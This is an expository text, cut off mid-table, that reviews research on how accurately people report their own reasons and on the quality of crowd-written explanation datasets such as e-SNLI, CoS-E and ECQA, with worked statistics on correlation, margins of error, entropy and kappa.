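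In a 1931 experiment that both sides in this debate cite, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked participants to tie them together. One solution was to tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step mentioned it. The people who left it out said the idea had come to them all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thought to remember.

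This doesn't explain everything Maier found. He showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. All of them said the useless hint had helped and the useful one had not. People who don't remember a step may still name one confidently, and Nisbett and Wilson were right to worry about this.

Ericsson and Simon also cite experiments in which people's statements matched their actions almost perfectly. In one, participants stated a rule for sorting cards before placing a card, and they put it where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This rules out a complete separation between words and behaviour. But stating a rule may lead people to follow it, so the result doesn't show that they would have used the same rule without stating it.

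Nisbett and Wilson disagree with Ericsson and Simon less than the titles of their papers suggest. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they were attending to, what they felt and planned, and often the intermediate results of their thinking. Ericsson and Simon observe that people can report almost exactly these things under their own theory. A researcher who wants faithful reports from annotators should therefore ask after each item, starting with an open question such as "What were you thinking?" If an annotator mentions yards without a prompt, that is better evidence that the thought occurred than a "yes" to "Did you think about where race tracks are?", but it is not evidence that the thought decided the label.

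### Scoring a self-report

For some decisions, a researcher can put a number on how accurate a person's account is. The method has four steps:

1. Record many choices between pairs of options that differ on known attributes. The options might be homes that differ in size, kitchen quality and quietness.
2. Find the weights that best predict the person's choices. A weight is a number for how much an attribute matters.
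3. Ask the person how much each attribute mattered to them.
4. Calculate the correlation between the fitted weights and the reported ones.

The second step needs a formula that turns weights into choices. A common one is the logistic formula, which gives the probability that the person chooses home A over home B:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βD))

D = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + w₃(a₃ − b₃)

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two homes' scores for size, on a scale from 0 to 1, and w₁ is the weight on size. The other terms cover the kitchen and quietness in the same way. D is how much better home A is overall, by this person's standards, and β measures how consistently the person picks the better home. If β is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either home, and if it is very large, they almost always pick the better one. A computer tries different weights and values of β until it finds those that make the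 recorded choices most probable. It usually does this with limits on the size of the weights, because doubling them all and halving β would give the same predictions.

Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for size, 0.5 for the kitchen and 0.1 for quietness, and β is 5. Home A scores 0.5 higher than home B for size, 0.4 lower for the kitchen and 0.2 higher for quietness. D is then 0.40 − 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22, and the formula gives a 75% chance that the person chooses home A.

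When asked for their weights, the person says 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. To correlate the two sets, the researcher first subtracts each set's mean from its weights. Both means happen to be 0.467.

| Attribute | Fitted weight | Reported weight | Fitted minus mean | Reported minus mean | Product of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.044 |
| Kitchen | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.233 | 0.008 |
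| Quietness | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.367 | −0.367 | 0.134 |

The products add up to about 0.187. The squared differences add up to 0.247 for the fitted weights and 0.207 for the reported ones, and the square root of 0.247 × 0.207 is 0.226. Dividing 0.187 by 0.226 gives a correlation of about 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match in pattern.

A correlation of 0.83 seems high for someone who said the kitchen mattered most when size did. With the reported weights, the chance of choosing home A would be only 55%. Most of the correlation comes from the person knowing that quietness hardly mattered. Correlation also ignores scale, so reported weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.05 would give the same 0.83. The average gap between fitted and reported weights, which is 0.13 in this example, is therefore a useful second measure.

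Early studies of this kind mostly tested stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, and reviewers at the time concluded that their self-insight was poor. Nisbett and Wilson were struck that almost all the studies had found at least some match. They suspected that these professionals were reciting rules they had learned in training. They suggested checking whether stockbrokers' reports of their own weights predict those weights any better than their beliefs about a colleague's weights do.

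### Homes and films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, used this method, but their check was a comparison with observers. Their five studies included 723 people who made choices and 421 observers, all in the United States. Each chooser made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, using a table that listed nine attributes of each option. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and people had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told the choosers to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

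Earlier researchers had usually assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. People might use a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute they care about, or look only at which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The possible combinations, including no shortcuts, make six choice methods. Only 40% of people used no shortcuts, so the older studies had probably fitted the wrong formula to many of their participants.

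After making their choices, people reported their weights and rated how well a description of each shortcut matched what they had done. The table compares their reports with the fitted results.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between fitted and reported weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
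| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between the weights (on a scale from −1 to 1) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Named the fully correct choice method (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These high correlations surprised people in the field. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. The scientists were much better at predicting how many people would name the correct method, with an average guess of 36%. More than half of the participants got at least part of their method wrong, even though the shortcuts had been described to them.

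A high correlation might only mean that people had watched themselves choose and drawn conclusions, as anyone else could. So each of the 421 observers saw all 100 choices of one participant and then reported that person's weights and method. The observers were paid more for greater accuracy and the original participants were not, but the observers still did worse. Their average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The original participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to name the correct method.

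This comparison is tougher than the one with the job application, where observers had seen only a summary of the details. Its result counts against the view that people know no more about their reasons than a well-informed stranger. But the choosers may have had other private information. Someone who already knew "I hate small homes" could report a high weight on size without having noticed how they made these particular choices. Morris and colleagues agree that this could be the whole explanation but think it unlikely, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age.

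### Where the evidence stops

The homes task made accurate reports easier in some ways. The attributes were listed in front of people, so nobody had to discover that traffic noise had influenced them. About half of the people used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The results are still high without these people, as the table shows. But only 15% used a single attribute for films, so the film results may be a better guide to more complicated choices.

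The design also left little room for effects of position, which the shoppers had failed to notice. Morris and colleagues shuffled the positions of the homes and excluded anyone who chose the same side in more than 80% of trials. That was sensible, since such people may not have been reading the table, but it means that the study can't show whether people notice the effects of position. The findings about stockings and homes are therefore compatible, because people can know how much they cared about size and still not know that they prefer whatever is on the right.

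Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues couldn't find out why. None of their tests and questionnaires reliably predicted accuracy, including one on how much insight people feel they have into themselves. So a researcher can't identify trustworthy annotators by asking people how well they know themselves. Some of the variation may be noise, since each person's correlation is calculated from only nine pairs of numbers.

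*What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, got a much less favourable result for food. Only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the attribute that had mattered most in their choices, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. The choices again involved nine attributes, but each person made only 27 of them, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed about 100 to measure one person's weights well. If the fitted weights are unreliable, some accurate reports will look wrong. The thesis is a reason not to assume that the results for homes apply to every choice, but it is weak evidence that people lack insight into their food choices.

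All this evidence about weights concerns preferences between options with a few separate, visible attributes. An annotator who ranks two summaries by accuracy, length and style is doing a fairly similar task, and a researcher could score that annotator's reports in the same way. The method also works on a language model that can make choices and state its weights.

Perception is different. A witness picks a face out of a line-up without consulting a list of features, and Ericsson and Simon would expect the witness to be able to report only the recognition. Grammar is probably similar. English speakers prefer "a big red dog" to "a red big dog", but most of them have never thought about the order of adjectives, and "it sounds wrong" may be the most faithful reason they can give. A linguist's rule would explain the phrase better, but it would be a less accurate report of what the speaker was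 thinking.

Natural language inference involves both. Understanding the two sentences is mostly automatic, but an annotator may then consciously wonder whether somebody could have a race track in their yard, and could report this if asked at once. To test whether the thought affected the label, a researcher can later give the same annotator similar items, mixed in with others, such as one in which the hypothesis has the dog running around "a stadium". If the annotator's only objection was that tracks aren't in yards, the label should change when the yard becomes a stadium. If the annotator still chooses "contradiction", the reason they gave was at best incomplete. Asking the annotator what they would say about such an item is less informative, because they may answer from a theory about themselves.

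## How human explanations are collected and how good they are

Annotators who report their thinking right after completing an item have some chance of describing a thought they actually had. For most of the large explanation datasets, workers instead saw an item with its answer and were asked why the answer was right. Whether their explanations can serve as references depends on the instructions and on how well the explanations were checked.

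Three datasets, all collected from crowd workers, show how much this matters. e-SNLI, the source of the race-dog item, covers natural language inference. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced CoS-E, which contains explanations of the answers to CommonsenseQA questions, in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. Shourya Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) created ECQA by collecting new explanations for the same questions under stricter rules.

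| | e-SNLI | CoS-E (version 1.11) | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | About 569,000 | 10,962 | 10,962 |
| Explanations per item | One for training items, three for the others | One | One |
| What workers had to do | Mark the words that explain the label, then use them in an explanation that makes sense without the item | Mark words in the question, then write at least four words | Explain why the answer is right and why the other options are wrong |
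| Sample item | The race dog (contradiction) | "What is the result of applying for job?" (being employed) | The same question |
| Sample explanation | "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." | "being employed applying for job" | "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed." A second sentence rejects the other options. |

### What a collector's choices do to the result

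Anyone collecting highlights must decide whether workers should mark just enough words to justify the label or every word that supports it. If a film review contains "great" twice, marking one is enough to justify calling the review positive. But a model's highlights that include both will then seem to conflict with the human's, when they are only more complete. Wiegreffe and Marasović therefore advise collecting complete highlights from people if they will be compared with a model's complete highlights.

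Some highlights can't justify the label. For neutral pairs, Camburu and colleagues told e-SNLI's workers to highlight words only in the hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is "A shirtless man wearing white shorts", and the hypothesis has the man running on the sidewalk. The worker highlighted "man" and "running on the sidewalk". The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention running, but those words alone can't show that. Free text can state this reason, but it is harder to control because workers can type anything.

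Collecting one explanation per item is cheaper than collecting three, but it hides any variation in people's reasons. A few datasets go further and keep several labels per item, each with its own explanation. With only one explanation per item, nothing offsets a careless worker's explanations. In CoS-E 1.11, "rivers flow trough valleys" is the explanation for 529 items, nearly 5% of the dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović think one person probably wrote all of them. Rajani and colleagues' automatic checks rejected explanations that had fewer than four words or were copied from the question, but this one has four words and hardly any question contains it. A cap on items per worker would have limited the damage. e-SNLI's workers also wrote many explanations each, 860 on average.

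The instructions also affect what counts as a good explanation in a dataset. Camburu and colleagues wanted explanations that made sense without the item. Such explanations may suit someone training a model, but a person who can already see both sentences about the dog doesn't need them to stand alone. An evaluator who uses e-SNLI as a reference shouldn't mark down a model's explanation for lacking a property that only the collectors wanted. ECQA's workers had to discuss every option and always started with the correct one, so a reader or a model can find the answer from the sentence order alone. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) recommends shuffling the sentences before training on them.

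Camburu's and Rajani's teams both tried to remove explanations that followed a template. Rajani and colleagues deleted sentences such as "[answer] is the only option that is obvious" and collected replacements. Camburu and colleagues listed 56 templates and had workers rewrite the explanations that came close to one, about 11% of the dataset. Most e-SNLI explanations still followed one of 28 patterns, such as "X is another form of Y".

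Wiegreffe and Marasović argue that following a pattern is not always a fault in an explanation, and they seem to be right. "A violin is an instrument" follows a pattern, but it contains all a reader needs to see why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. "[Answer] is the only option that is obvious" fits every question, so it doesn't explain the answer to any of them. The quality of a patterned explanation depends on whether the words that fill the gaps give a specific reason for its label.

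Collectors can also pay a second group of workers to judge or edit what the first group wrote. Wiegreffe and Marasović prefer editing because it repairs poor explanations and brings in more than one person's view. For *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023), a dataset about unlikely outcomes, GPT-4 edited about 41,000 crowd-written explanations, adding details. This may well improve them, but some of the reasons come from a model, so the edited set is no longer a sample of how people explain things.

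### Explaining somebody else's label

Rajani and colleagues call a model's explanation reasoning if the model writes it before choosing an answer, and rationalization if the model already has the answer. They don't accept rationalization as commonsense reasoning. But the human workers who wrote CoS-E's explanations could also see the answer, so by the same standard their explanations are rationalizations too.

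A worker who disagrees with the race-dog label can still argue for it, and could write the same sentence as a worker who agrees. So could a worker who never forms a view because the label is already on the screen and there are hundreds of items to get through.

That sentence is a justification of the label, and a reader can judge whether the argument is sound. It is not a report of how the worker reached the label, because the workers were given the label and did not have to reach it. Even a worker who agrees with it may do so only because it was already there.

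SNLI writers made up each hypothesis to fit a label, so for most items nobody inferred the label from the two sentences. An accurate account of where the race-dog label came from may therefore be that the writer needed a false caption and thought of a yard.

When the same person can't both label and explain each item, Wiegreffe and Marasović suggest asking explainers whether they agree with the label. The question takes little effort to add, and it lets an evaluator set aside explanations by people who disagreed.

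The problem also arises when models write the explanations. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) had models explain labels they were given for persuasive images, and warns that the explanations may be plausible but have little basis in the images.

### How to audit a dataset

A computer can find some of the worst explanations. Sorting CoS-E by how often each explanation occurs would bring the one about rivers and valleys to the top. Copying is also easy to search for. *NILE* (2020), which presents a system that explains natural language inference, dropped every e-SNLI training explanation that contained the whole premise or the whole hypothesis. This removed roughly 3% of the training items and left about 532,000.

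Somebody then has to read a random sample of the explanations. Camburu and colleagues graded 1,000 from e-SNLI and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment. The entailment rate may be higher because a hypothesis that follows from the premise often just repeats part of it, which leaves the worker little to say.

Another sample of 1,000 would have given a slightly different figure. If p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of explanations, the approximate 95% margin of error is

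1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.0962 and n = 1,000, the product 0.0962 × 0.9038 is 0.0869, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0000869. The square root is 0.0093, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The error rate for the whole dataset is therefore probably between 7.8% and 11.4%. The formula treats each explanation as either right or wrong, so if graders give partial marks, the true margin is a little smaller.

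The margin of error grows as samples shrink. If a third of the 1,000 items were entailment, the margin on the 19.55% figure is about 4.3 points. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) notes that researchers who use e-SNLI to evaluate a system typically compare only 50 to 100 explanations by hand. At an error rate near 10%, the margin is about 8 points for 50 explanations and 6 for 100. Such a comparison could distinguish two systems only if they differed a lot.

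The margin of error covers only sampling error. Graders may also be lenient, particularly if they built the dataset, and they may interpret "Is this explanation correct?" in different ways. It is better to ask at least two graders, separately, whether they accept the label, whether each statement is true, whether the statements support the label, and whether those statements add anything to the item. The audits by other researchers show that the answers can differ a great deal.

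### Two audits of commonsense explanations

Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a model to explain its own answers. For comparison, they had crowd workers rate the explanations in the datasets. For each of 100 examples per dataset, five raters said whether the explanation supported the answer. Each batch of ten included a question with a known answer, to catch raters who weren't paying attention. An explanation passed if most of its raters called it good.

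By this standard, 78% of e-SNLI's explanations passed, but only 16% of CoS-E's did. Some CoS-E explanations have nothing to do with the question. For example, the explanation for answering "printer" to "What do you fill with ink to print?" is "health complications". Explanations from the model trained on this data passed more often, at 90% for e-SNLI and 30% for CoS-E. The model had probably learned what a typical explanation looks like without learning individual workers' mistakes.

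The 22% failure rate for e-SNLI explanations is more than twice the error rate that Camburu and colleagues found. With only 100 examples, the margin of error is about 8 points, but even a true rate of 14% would be above the top of Camburu's range. The two teams probably applied different standards. Camburu and colleagues knew the task thoroughly and may have accepted explanations that outsiders found unconvincing.

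Sun and colleagues asked more narrowly whether the explanations in CoS-E and ECQA give the reader any background information, and they tested this in three ways.

In a pilot study, three raters saw the ECQA and CoS-E explanations for each of 120 questions and said whether each added useful background. By majority vote, ECQA's explanation did so for 85.8% of the questions and CoS-E's for 30.0%.

Next, Sun and colleagues wrote empty explanations by turning the question and its answer into a statement, such as "A human can find clothes at dress shop that aren't pants." Raters compared these with the real explanations, imagining that they had to explain the answer to someone without the necessary background. In 100 CoS-E cases, they rejected both explanations 92 times, preferred the empty one 5 times and preferred the real one 3 times. For ECQA, they preferred the real explanation in 73% of cases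 and the empty one in 9%.

Finally, one of the researchers sorted all 1,221 explanations in CoS-E's development set by hand.

| Does the explanation add background? | Does it give away the answer? | Share of CoS-E | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 4.83% | "Air cannot stay in any object that has a hole in it" |
| Yes | Yes | 6.72% | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" |
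| No | No | 43.65% | "This word is most relevant" |
| No | Yes | 44.80% | "discount shop retail shop" |

So 88.45% of the explanations added no background. Sun and colleagues' abstract gives 93%, and the pilot study implies 70%. The hand count is the best of the three because it covers the whole development set and uses fixed definitions. It depends heavily on one person's judgement, but three co-authors also sorted 100 of the explanations, and their agreement on background was moderate (0.65, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). CoS-E is a poor set of reference explanations even if the true figure is 70%.

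ECQA's explanations give away the answer more often than CoS-E's. People who saw the explanation but not the question could pick the correct option for 78% of ECQA items and 43% of CoS-E items. Giving away the answer isn't a fault in itself, since an explanation of "being employed" will naturally mention employment, but a reader may approve of an explanation just because it names the right answer.

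CommonsenseQA's questions need background knowledge, unlike the pair about the sleeping man, so a dataset whose explanations rarely supply it does not serve the purpose of the task.

### Whether explanations are valid arguments

An argument is logically valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Valentino, Pratt-Hartman and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, applied this standard to explanations from three datasets. They used entailment items from e-SNLI and multiple-choice science questions from Worldtree and QASC. Experts wrote the Worldtree explanations, while crowd workers built the QASC ones by combining two facts from a fixed collection.

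For each item, they listed the explanation's sentences and any facts in the item as premises, and wrote the answer as a conclusion. They then translated everything into formal logic and checked whether the conclusion followed. If it didn't, they looked for the reason.

| Result | e-SNLI (entailment) | Worldtree | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, with no redundant premise | 31.4% | 12.2% | 17.6% |
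| Valid, with a redundant premise | 31.4% | 26.5% | 7.8% |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 17.6% | 38.8% | 21.6% |
| Invalid because of a logical error | 9.8% | 6.1% | 17.6% |
| No recognizable argument | 9.8% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| All invalid arguments | 37.3% | 61.2% | 74.5% |

Valentino and colleagues conclude that most of the explanations are invalid, but that is an average over three quite different datasets, and most of those in e-SNLI were valid. The samples were small. The paper reports 100 items per dataset, but its percentages correspond to whole numbers of items only if there were about 50. With that sample size, the margin of error on e-SNLI's 37.3% is about 13 points. The two annotators agreed on the category of only 72% of the items they both labeled.

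A Worldtree question about bean plants shows how strict the test is. The question asks which trait is unaffected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. Most readers would be satisfied with the explanation that seed type is an inherited characteristic, inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and the environment affects acquired characteristics.

But the explanation doesn't rule out that the environment also affects inherited characteristics. Valentino and colleagues were willing to read it as meaning that the environment affects *only* acquired ones. Even on that reading, the argument needs the premise that if a change in the environment affects something, the environment affects it. The explanation didn't state this premise, so they counted the argument as invalid.

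This standard is too strict for everyday reasons. People leave out what they expect the listener to know, and Valentino and colleagues themselves attribute the missing premises to this habit. The race-dog explanation would fail too, because of its unstated assumptions. An explanation that listed them all would be tedious, and few readers would learn more from it.

Validity is also too easy to achieve. An explanation that only repeats the conclusion is valid, and Valentino and colleagues found that this happened quite often in e-SNLI. An argument from a false premise can be valid too. One e-SNLI item asks whether a man who leans over a pickup truck is touching it, and the explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it." The conclusion follows from this premise, but the premise is false because someone can lean over a truck without touching it.

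A fairer standard would be whether readers who know the task could easily supply what is missing, and whether what they supply is true. If we don't count arguments that a plausible premise would fix, the failure rate drops to 19.6% for e-SNLI and 22.4% for Worldtree, but is still 52.9% for QASC. Deciding what is plausible takes judgement, since a generous enough reader could fix any explanation by adding "and if that is so, the label is right".

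Full validity is sometimes worth the extra effort. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* proposes using formal proofs as explanations for natural language inference, partly because automatic scoring of e-SNLI's free text is unreliable. A proof leaves no gaps for the reader to fill, but it is much less like what an annotator would write.

### Human explanations against GPT-3's

If many references are poor, a model might write better ones. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They gave it 8 to 24 example items with answers and explanations, then asked it to explain a new item whose correct answer was supplied. Three crowd workers compared GPT-3's explanation with the dataset's own, for 250 items per dataset.

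At first the examples in the prompt came from the datasets. Wiegreffe and colleagues then replaced the explanations in these examples with carefully written ones of their own. The table also gives agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Dataset | Who wrote the examples in the prompt | Raters preferred the dataset's explanation | Tie | Raters preferred GPT-3's | Alpha |
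|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | Crowd workers | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | The researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | Crowd workers | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | The researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | Crowd workers | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | The researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

With the better prompts, GPT-3's explanations did much better than CoS-E's, about as well as ECQA's and slightly worse than e-SNLI's. CoS-E's explanations are very poor, and GPT-3 had help from careful human writers that the crowd workers didn't have, so the first result doesn't show that GPT-3 explains things better than people do. When the prompt contained CoS-E's own explanations, GPT-3 also sometimes wrote "rivers flow trough valleys".

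Raters also disagreed a lot about individual items. Wiegreffe and colleagues later generated five explanations per item and trained a second model to pick the one that people would most likely accept. Raters then preferred GPT-3's explanation to ECQA's by 70.1% to 19.9%, but agreement between raters was very low (alpha = 0.05). This can happen if every rater prefers GPT-3's explanation about 70% of the time, but each on different items. In that case, the result is evidence of raters' general taste, but very weak evidence of which explanation of a particular item is better.

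An explanation can win a comparison without being good, so raters also judged whether each explanation was acceptable in its own right. GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation, but not reliably at the first attempt. All three raters accepted its explanation for 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA items and 31.5% of the natural language inference items. When they could choose from five explanations, they all accepted at least one for 79.5% and 51.2% of the items.

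Raters' judgments also differ from Sun and colleagues' criteria. Acceptance barely correlated with whether an explanation contained new information (0.05) and correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31), so a fluent explanation that adds nothing could do well with these raters and fail Sun and colleagues' audit.

GPT-3's explanations were also justifications, because it was given the correct answer before it wrote them. It could explain the correct answer competently even for items it would have got wrong on its own. Wiegreffe and colleagues warn that such explanations could lead people to trust a model without good reason.

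### Comparisons with newer models

These results are out of date. The GPT-3 of 2021 had not been trained to follow instructions, and the models of 2026 write far better. No one seems to have published a study in which people rate a 2025 or 2026 model's explanations against those in e-SNLI, CoS-E or ECQA. Since GPT-3 came within nine points of e-SNLI, raters would very probably prefer a current model's explanations to those in all three datasets, but this would mainly confirm that the datasets' human explanations are weak.

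*LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) compares ChatGPT's and human experts' explanations of whether online rumours are true. Six people rated the explanations on a five-point scale. They found ChatGPT's more persuasive (4.12 to 3.67) and more informative (4.13 to 3.81), but less concise and only about as sound (3.67 to 3.63). The study covered only ten claims, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, the raters found ChatGPT's explanations more persuasive without finding them clearly sounder, which is a good reason not to use people's overall preference as a measure of quality.

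An explanation may change what raters think of the answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's arguments for and against an answer changed how plausible people found it. A rater who doubted the race-dog label might be persuaded by a fluent defence of it, and then rate the defence highly because the label now seems right. Asking raters for their own label before they see any explanation would reveal this.

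High ratings also don't guarantee that an explanation is useful. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026), a clinical expert rated model-written explanations of dementia predictions highly for medical accuracy and for keeping to the patient's record. Yet training a model to write such explanations before its prediction made the predictions worse. On e-SNLI, human explanations helped other models more than model-written ones did, according to *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025).

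### Cheap collection or human limits

At least some of these faults seem to come from hurried, poorly supervised crowd work. The best evidence is ECQA, which used a stricter procedure than CoS-E. Both cover the same questions, but 85.8% of ECQA's explanations add background, compared with only 30.0% of CoS-E's. Task difficulty can't explain this gap, so the stricter procedure must account for most of it.

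Wiegreffe and colleagues' comparison of prompts also suggests that careful writers can improve on the explanations in existing datasets, even ECQA. Raters preferred GPT-3's explanations when the prompt used examples written by the researchers rather than examples from the dataset, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E and by 74.7% to 15.9% for ECQA. This evidence is indirect, because nobody rated the researchers' own explanations.

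Experts wrote Worldtree's explanations, and they made fewer logical errors than the crowd workers behind e-SNLI and QASC. But they left out plausible premises more often than either group, possibly because the science questions need longer arguments than e-SNLI's items do. Expertise didn't prevent omissions, and much of what the experts left out didn't need to be stated.

Experts are also expensive. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) studied passages that medical experts had picked out of pathology reports as reasons for a classification. The researchers considered these passages highly plausible, because experts had chosen them, but not necessarily faithful. Adding them to the training data helped a model less than adding more labelled reports did, and the researchers doubt they were worth the effort.

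Better collection may not be enough for some tasks. Wiegreffe and Marasović mention spotting lies and predicting whether an offender will commit another crime as tasks that people may struggle to explain even after intensive training. If people can't do a task well or say how they do it, their explanations are guesses, and paying them more will mostly improve the writing.

Cheap collection is probably to blame for the ungrammatical, irrelevant and empty explanations, which are also the easiest to find and replace. Better pay, training and editing would have caught the typo in "rivers flow trough valleys", but they wouldn't settle whether "not usually" is strong enough to support "contradiction", because careful people can disagree about that. Even a well-paid expert who explains a label that somebody else chose is writing a justification for it.

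## Telling annotator mistakes from real differences in reasoning

Annotators can disagree for good reasons, but they also misread sentences, forget instructions and click on the wrong option. In a dataset that records only labels, a mistake looks the same as a considered objection, so an evaluator who deletes every unpopular label will delete both. Collecting more labels solves part of the problem, but the evaluator also needs the annotators' reasons, and may have to ask the annotators later whether they still accept them.

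### When more annotators don't remove the disagreement

If people disagreed only because of random slips, their judgements would scatter around a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 500 sentence pairs from five datasets, including SNLI. Fifty people judged each pair by moving a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After removing unreliable raters, the researchers had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. For each pair, they fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could have several peaks to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten ratings they had held back.

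One peak was enough to describe the ratings for most pairs, but for 20% of all pairs, the mixture had a second peak that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. Allowing extra peaks also generally improved predictions of the held-back ratings, so the peaks weren't due to chance in one sample. For one pair, people disagreed about whether swatting something has to be forceful.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences leave out details, which people fill in differently. They gave people single words, whole sentences or full paragraphs to compare. Disagreement increased with more context, from a variance of 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Fatigue from judging longer texts could explain some of the increase, but it wouldn't easily explain why people also split into separate groups more often with sentences and paragraphs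 than with single words.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels per item. It includes 1,514 SNLI items on which only three of the original five labels had matched. Annotators first had to pass a test of five easy items, which about 40% of candidates failed. Easy items also appeared at random during the work, and anyone who got too many wrong was blocked.

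When 100 new annotators labeled each item, some of the old disagreements disappeared and others remained. One SNLI item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and its hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The original labels were three for entailment and two for neutral, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Another item describes a person gliding under a huge parachute, and its hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. It had the same 3–2 split, and the new annotators divided 50–50.

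Nie and colleagues tested whether such results were stable by having a separate group of 100 people label 200 of the SNLI items. The second group's most popular label matched the first group's on 94% of the items, but matched the original five-person majority on only 77.5%. For items like these, five labels are too few to establish even which answer is most popular.

### Measuring disagreement

Entropy is a common measure of how divided people are over an item. If pᵢ is the share of annotators who chose label i, the entropy in bits is

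H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For a 3–2 split, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the entropy is 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97 bits. The entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, 1 bit for an even split between two labels, and 1.58 bits for an even split among three, which is the maximum for natural language inference.

The headphones and parachute items both had an entropy of 0.97 with five labels, but 0.37 and 1.00 respectively with 100. Small samples often mislead in this way. Even if 80% of all annotators would choose the same label, a sample of five will split 3–2 about a quarter of the time.

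Entropy also ignores which labels are involved. A 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits whether it is between contradiction and neutral or between contradiction and entailment, although the second is a much sharper conflict. Entropy can't show whether the minority made a mistake, either.

When two people label or sort many items, the percentage on which they agree can be misleading too. Suppose both choose "neutral" 90% of the time without reading anything. They will agree on 82% of items by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over luck the two people achieved:

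κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In a study described below, two researchers sorted 101 pairs of explanations and agreed on 89.1%. Given how often each researcher used each category, they would have agreed on about 58% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.891 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.74. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of annotators and can give partial credit when their sets of labels overlap.

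A stable split or a low kappa doesn't prove that both answers are defensible. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, although typically only one label was correct. If half of all people misread a sentence in the same way, another hundred annotators will also split about evenly.

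### Sorting the reasons

The reasons annotators give can show why they disagree and why they agree. *LiTEx* sorts explanations into eight kinds so that large numbers of them can be compared. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of reason | What the explanation relies on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "'He' is the man in the first sentence." |
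| Syntactic | A change in sentence structure that keeps the meaning | "'The dog chased the cat' means the cat was chased by the dog." |
| Semantic | The meanings of words | "A violin is an instrument." |
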